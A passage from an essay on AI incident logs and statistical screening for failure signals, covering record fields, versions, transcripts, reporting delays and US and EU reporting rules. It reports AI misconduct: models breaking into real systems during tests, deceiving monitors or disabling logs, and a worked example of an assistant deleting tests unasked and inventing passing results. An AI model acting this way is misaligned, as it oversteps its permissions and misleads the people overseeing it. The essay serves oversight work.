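Even a complete record may not explain the behaviour. In the four cases of unauthorised access, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to real systems. The transcripts are enough to show that the break-ins happened and that the test environment needed fixing. Determining whether Claude would knowingly attack a real company requires a closer reading of its reasoning and further tests.

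A developer should also require less evidence before investigating when the possible harm is greater. If an investigation takes two working days and only five in 100 find a real problem, finding each real problem takes 40 days of work on average. That is too much for an occasional wrong citation, which can wait until there are enough reports to calculate a ratio. But 40 days is well worth spending to discover that a model breaks into other companies' systems or deceives the people monitoring it, so a developer should investigate the first credible transcript of failures like these.

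## What AI incident logs would have to record

Most corrections for masking depend on details that are often impossible to recover later, such as transcripts and the version involved in each incident, which a developer needs to calculate failure rates by version. The record can be short, but existing reporting schemes cover only part of it.

### An example record

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to repair a program. The assistant deletes a folder of old tests without being asked, then tells the user that every test passed. An automatic classifier flags the deletion the same day. The user complains two weeks later, after reading a news story about a similar case.

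| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Incident number | 30,907 |
| Linked reports | Classifier flag, 4 May; user complaint, 19 May |
| Systems and roles | Coding assistant 3.2 (deleted the files); language model M, April release (chose the action) |
| Failure modes | Unauthorised action: unrequested deletion. False statement: invented test results |
| Evidence | Full action log, held by the developer |
| Event date | 4 May |
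| Raised by | File-access classifier, version 7; a user, after news coverage on 17 May |
| Task and permissions | Editing code, with permission to change files |

Usage counts belong in a separate table, because sessions without failures produce no reports. In this example, version 3.2 of the assistant ran 600,000 sessions in May.

The cell of the two-by-two table in which the incident belongs depends on which pair the analyst is screening.

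| Pair being screened | Cell for this incident |
|---|---|
| Assistant 3.2 and unrequested deletion | a |
| Assistant 3.2 and invented test results | a |
| Assistant 3.2 and jailbreaks | b |
| Model M and unrequested deletion | a |
| A different assistant and unrequested deletion | c |
| A different assistant and jailbreaks | d |

The incident has two failure modes and two linked reports, but it adds only one to any table's total. Suppose it is the last of the 12 deletions in the first worked example, where the assistant had 400 records and deletion made up 1% of all other records. It raises the PRR from 2.8 to 3.0. If the analyst counted the flag and the complaint separately, the PRR would be 3.2.

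### Versions and other systems

Without the exact version, an analyst can't compare a new release with older ones, and records about the older ones may hide its faults. Suppose 1,600 of the other records in that example concern earlier versions of the same assistant, and eight of them describe deletions. If the records include only the product's name, the assistant has 20 deletions in 2,000 records (1%) and the other products have 88 in 8,000 (1.1%). The PRR falls from 3.0 to 0.91, so the signal disappears.

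A model's public name may not be specific enough for an incident log. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model in April 2025. Users complained that it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. The model kept the same name, so a report that gives only "GPT-4o" doesn't show which version caused the problem.

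Sidhu and colleagues recommend recording a model's configuration as well as its version, and keeping a dated log of changes to training, safety filters and the tools the model can use. Analysts can't separate versions that the log never distinguished, though they can always combine versions with too few records to study separately.

The record should also name every system involved, because the fault may lie in a model that several products share. Suppose model M also runs other products, which have 600 records in total. If 18 of those records (3%) describe deletions, the same share as for the assistant, the model is the likely cause. If only three do (0.5%), the cause is more likely in the assistant itself, such as its instructions or tools. Without this field, the analyst can't make that comparison or use regression to separate the effects of the two systems. When removing a masking system's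 reports, the analyst also can't tell which ones to keep because they involve the system being screened.

The role each system played is often uncertain at first. Sidhu and colleagues propose a reporting template that distinguishes the main system from other contributors and lets reporters mark dates and the number of people affected as known, estimated or unknown. Allowing the same labels for systems would make sense, so that an organisation like Epoch AI, which didn't know which models had attacked its website, could still file a usable report.

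### Labels and transcripts

If each record has only one label, an analyst can't tell how many reports of a rarer failure would be lost by removing the hallucination reports. The example record has a label for each failure, so it would still count as a deletion after the analyst removed the false statements.

Labels should have at least two levels, such as "unauthorised action" and "unrequested deletion", so that analysts can screen both broad and narrow categories. An "unclassified" option at each level would let reviewers record behaviour that doesn't fit, such as an unfamiliar kind of unauthorised action, without forcing it into an existing category. But the option is useful only if somebody regularly rereads the unclassified records and looks for patterns.

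Logs would have to keep transcripts so that reviewers could apply new labels to old records. Suppose a developer adds the label "invented test results" in June, and reviewers apply it to 20 of the next 1,000 records, all about a new version. None of the 9,000 earlier records has the label, so the failure appears to be unique to the new version. If reviewers reread the old transcripts, they might find 180 cases, the same 2% rate. A one-line summary such as "assistant made a false statement" wouldn't have enough detail for reviewers to find those cases.

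The public databases have the same problem. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, but Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database.

The obvious objection to keeping transcripts is privacy, because they can contain medical details, company secrets or anything else a user typed. Removing names doesn't fully solve this, since researchers have shown that attackers can sometimes identify people in supposedly anonymous data. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that most transparency about AI models doesn't threaten privacy, but they make an exception for detailed usage data, and transcripts are surely at least as sensitive.

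A reasonable compromise would be for the developer to keep the transcript and share only the labels, dates and versions. A regulator that wanted to count a new failure mode could ask the developer to recode its old transcripts and have an independent auditor check a sample. The developer could also delete most ordinary sessions. If a failure occurs five times per million sessions, a random 1% of 100 million sessions would still contain about five examples, with a 99% chance of at least one. But the sample would probably miss a failure that had happened only once, and an auditor can check only what the developer has kept.

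### Dates, sources and duplicates

An analyst needs the dates of both the event and each report to correct for reporting delays. Suppose assistant 3.2 ran only 60,000 sessions in June because most users had moved to a newer version, and all 12 deletions happened in May but six of the reports arrived in June.

| Counted by | Deletions per million sessions in May | In June |
|---|---|---|
| Event date | 20 | 0 |
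| Report date | 10 | 100 |

By report date, the assistant seems to have become ten times as dangerous in a month when it deleted nothing.

The record should also show who or what raised each report. If a detector did, the record should include its version, because a better detector finds more failures even when the model hasn't changed. If a person did, the analyst needs to know whether it was a user, an employee, a journalist or a lawyer. Qi and colleagues showed how strongly lawsuits had distorted the osteonecrosis reports by calculating a separate ratio for reports from health professionals.

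Publicity is harder to record, since people may not know what prompted them to report. A separate, dated list of major news stories and lawsuits would let an analyst repeat the calculation without the reports that followed them. Publicity also affects which failures people notice. Dai and colleagues suggest that the April 2025 problem with GPT-4o got a quick response partly because it was easy to illustrate in a funny or alarming post. Reddit accounts of ChatGPT apparently feeding users' spiritual delusions described severe mental health crises but did not lead to such decisive action. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that this problem was probably also harder to fix.

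Reports of the same incident need a shared incident number. Without one, an analyst may treat a dozen articles about one incident, or thousands of flags from one automated attack, as independent events. Linking duplicates is better than deleting them because each may contain information the others lack. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study of aircraft collisions with wildlife, which found that air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the American aviation regulator's database and added information to another 7% that had also come from other sources.

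The template from Sidhu and colleagues would link a first report to its follow-ups, but the reporter has to supply the incident number. A user and a developer who reported the same deletion separately would get different numbers, so the receiving body would still have to match the two reports.

### Usage counts and commercial secrecy

To calculate failure rates, the developer needs the number of sessions for each version and month, preferably divided by task and by what the system had permission to do. The developer should also record how many of those sessions each detector checked. If a classifier checked only half of the sessions, its count leaves out any failures in the other half.

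Companies disclose little of this. Bommasani and colleagues report that in the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, 14 major developers scored an average of 15% for openness about how people use their models, the lowest score of any area. For models that anyone can download, even the developer may not know the figures. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the companies hosting such models could regularly report downloads, queries or users. Download counts are a poor substitute for session counts, though, because one download might serve a single hobbyist or a million customers.

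Exact usage figures could help competitors, so companies have a legitimate reason not to publish them. Bommasani and colleagues argue that companies can give commercially sensitive information to a government at little risk if the government keeps it secure. For public use, rounded figures would often be good enough. If a developer rounded each session count to the nearest power of two, each count would be off by a factor of at most 1.41, and the ratio of two failure rates would be off by a factor of at most two. A fivefold difference would appear as a 2.5-fold to tenfold difference, which is still worth investigating.

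### What existing schemes ask for

The table compares the main schemes with the template from Sidhu and colleagues. The entries for the two public databases are based on Agarwal and Nene's comparison of their fields in May 2024.

| Scheme | Information recorded or requested | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Description, date, developer, deployer, people harmed | Alleged harm or near harm |
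| AIAAIC Repository | Description, date, developer, deployer, system names, purpose, issues, harms, media trigger | A public event that causes or could cause harm |
| OECD common reporting framework | 29 criteria, including autonomy, interacting systems, causes and harms | Harm that has occurred |
| EU AI Act reporting template | Product identifiers, software version, start, end and detection dates, likely cause | A serious incident, such as a death or serious property damage |
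| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Date, why the event qualifies, short description, whether internal use was involved | A critical safety incident |
| Sidhu and colleagues' template | Model version, role of each system, three dates, harms, suspected causes | Not specified |

Neither public database had a field for version or usage. The AI Incident Database groups articles about the same event, which largely solves the problem of duplicates. The EU template is better on versions and dates, but it doesn't define the end date, which could be when the company fixed the system or when the harm stopped. The OECD framework is better on circumstances, such as how independently a system was acting and whether several systems interacted.

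The template from Sidhu and colleagues comes closest to what masking analysis needs. But it classifies harms and causes, not failure modes, and has no field for a transcript, a detector version or total usage. Their separate guidelines for developers fill some of these gaps. They recommend, based partly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, that developers log inputs, outputs and model versions, and track user reports and news coverage. They also say that rules that suppress repeated alerts must not hide new kinds of anomaly.

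The American state laws require the least information. SB 53, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) list the same four items, which don't include the model's name or version. A company would probably name the model in its description, but an analyst would have to extract the name from the text. Both laws require a state office to set up a reporting mechanism that "includes all of the following". That wording seems to set a minimum, so the offices may be able to add fields to their forms without new legislation.

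California already collects incident reports from developers and the public through a confidential portal, linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Cal OES's first annual report on the incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect the same day and gives developers 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California. New York opened registration for large developers in November 2026, and its attorney general has since announced an enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also passed a law requiring incident reports for the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

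Outsiders will see little of the data. New York's reports are exempt from its public records law, and from 2028 the state will publish only anonymised, aggregated information. If it publishes only separate totals for each developer and each kind of incident, outsiders won't be able to fill in a two-by-two table. Counts for each combination of developer and kind of incident would be much more useful, but with so few developers, it might be difficult to publish them without revealing who the developers are.

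### Thresholds that exclude harmless first cases

Adding fields to an incident log can't help if the first instance of a new behaviour never qualifies for a report. The assistant in the example deleted some old tests and lied about it. The EU's definition of a serious incident excludes this case because it caused no serious harm. The AI Incident Database might accept it, but only if somebody submitted it.

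It would not count as a critical safety incident in California or New York either. Three of New York's four categories require actual harm: injury or death after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), injury or death after a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

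The fourth category covers models that deceive their developers. It doesn't require injury, but the deception must materially increase catastrophic risk. A model that once turned off a log during a minor task might not qualify, although a safety researcher would want to know about it. The false murder tip wouldn't qualify either, because Claude misled the police, not Anthropic.

*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans in response to alarm over rogue AI, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

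One remedy would be for developers to file a short, confidential report the first time they confirm a behaviour that has no label, or that they haven't seen before in that family of models, whether or not it caused harm. Drug regulation offers a partial precedent, since the FDA classifies adverse events by whether they were unexpected as well as by how serious they were.

The rule would need protection against abuse, since a developer could avoid reporting new behaviour by filing it under a familiar label. For example, it could call the invented test results an ordinary hallucination. Auditors could discourage this by reading a random sample of transcripts under each familiar label.

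### The Stanford proposal and the burden of reporting

The best-known case for starting with narrow rules is *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a Stanford University paper by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025). They propose that AI developers must report a small set of severe events, while users and other companies could report less serious ones voluntarily. They argue that regulators know far less than companies about what AI systems do in practice, and that testing before release can't anticipate every use. Reports would give regulators evidence about which risks are real without requiring every model to get approval first.

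They want the mandatory part to be narrow because vague or broad criteria bring in many minor and inconsistent reports, which overwhelm the agency and make real threats harder to find. The limited number of reviewers is again the problem, and it is a serious objection to requiring companies to report everything. A company that had 10,000 flags a day and spent 15 minutes reporting each would need more than 300 full-time staff, and the regulator would still have to read the reports.

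Reporting only first instances would take much less time. Twenty new behaviours a month at two hours each would take 40 hours. The detailed log needn't add much work either, because software can fill in the version, time and detector. People would mainly assign labels and identify duplicates, and they could concentrate on new or serious cases.

The proposal's initial criteria are narrow, but its examples of events that companies should have to report include "emergent malicious behavior", and it recommends regular reviews so that regulators can change the criteria as they learn. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend starting with narrow criteria, but add that the definition must be broad enough to include unforeseen risks. Several people worked on both documents, so their agreement isn't independent support.

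Sources disagree somewhat about what a reporting system would cost. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a short version of the proposal, says that it doesn't necessarily require massive new spending. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that mandatory reporting of American cyberattacks will cost billions of dollars over ten years. That programme covers 16 sectors, including energy, transport and finance, so a system for a handful of AI developers should cost far less. The cost would rise quickly if every business using AI had to take part.

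Gailmard and colleagues would use existing systems where possible, sending reports of AI failures in medical devices to the FDA and those in aviation to the aviation safety system. This gets the reports to people who understand the setting, but it could scatter reports about one model across several agencies. If the model invented measurements in both hospitals and cockpits, each agency might see only one or two cases. The cross-referencing they recommend would work only if every agency recorded the same model name and version.

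People who make voluntary reports also need some protection. Pilots and other aviation workers who report safety problems to a system that NASA runs for the regulator get some immunity from penalties. Wei and Heim explain that a system for learning from mistakes often needs different rules from one for punishing them, because people won't volunteer information that could get them fined. New York can fine large developers up to $1 million for a first failure to report a qualifying incident and up to $3 million for later ones. These fines give developers a reason to report the clear cases, but harmless first instances might be better sent to a separate body that can't impose fines.

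Even mandatory reporting misses events. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with required reports of vaccine reactions. Dai and colleagues therefore want the people affected by an AI system to be able to report problems directly, with each collection of reports covering one system. These reports could reveal failures that the developer's detectors weren't designed to find. Users could also attach their own transcripts, which avoids some of the privacy problem. But the reports would also reflect publicity and differences in who reports. An analyst should screen them separately from the developer's automatic flags, then compare the results.

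Someone has to look for patterns across the reports. Dai and colleagues contrast the American vaccine database, which officials search for unusual patterns, with a government database of complaints about financial companies. The agency that runs the complaints database forwards each complaint to the company, which must respond. Outside researchers have found troubling patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from analysing them as a whole.

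### Whether pooled data would be large enough

The critical incidents that the state laws cover are probably too rare for disproportionality analysis. If all the states together received 20 reports a year, a system and a failure mode that each appeared in 1% of them would be expected to appear together by chance in only 0.002 reports a year. Investigators should read such reports individually anyway.

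Pooling reports of less serious incidents would be more useful. Suppose ten developers each contributed 200 separate incidents a month, or 24,000 a year in total. The expected count for the same pair would be 2.4 a year, and if the true rate were three times that, there would be a 97% chance of at least three such incidents within a year. For narrower categories or rarer failures, even this pool would be too small, and a developer's own log might contain more cases than the pool.

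Pooling also introduces errors, because a developer with good detectors would report more failures than one that barely looks, and would appear to have the more dangerous models. To reduce this problem, the analyst could stratify the data by developer. If the same failure became more common at several developers at once, the cause might be a shared tool or a new kind of attack.

Duplicates would become more common too. The maker of a coding assistant and the maker of its underlying model might both report the same deletion, and each might have to send a report to three states. The states would need a shared number for each incident and a way to exchange confidential reports. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests using a platform that financial regulators already have. New York's law allows its office to pass reports to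 other government bodies and keeps those reports exempt from public disclosure.

Developers could pool much of the data without sharing any transcripts. A table of monthly incident counts for 100 model versions and 200 failure modes would have 240,000 entries over a year, which would fit in a spreadsheet. Developers would also need to add session totals, detector versions and the number of incidents with each combination of labels.

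But a common way to protect privacy in such tables is to hide any count below about five. That would remove nearly every new failure mode when it first appeared, so at least regulators would need to see the small counts.
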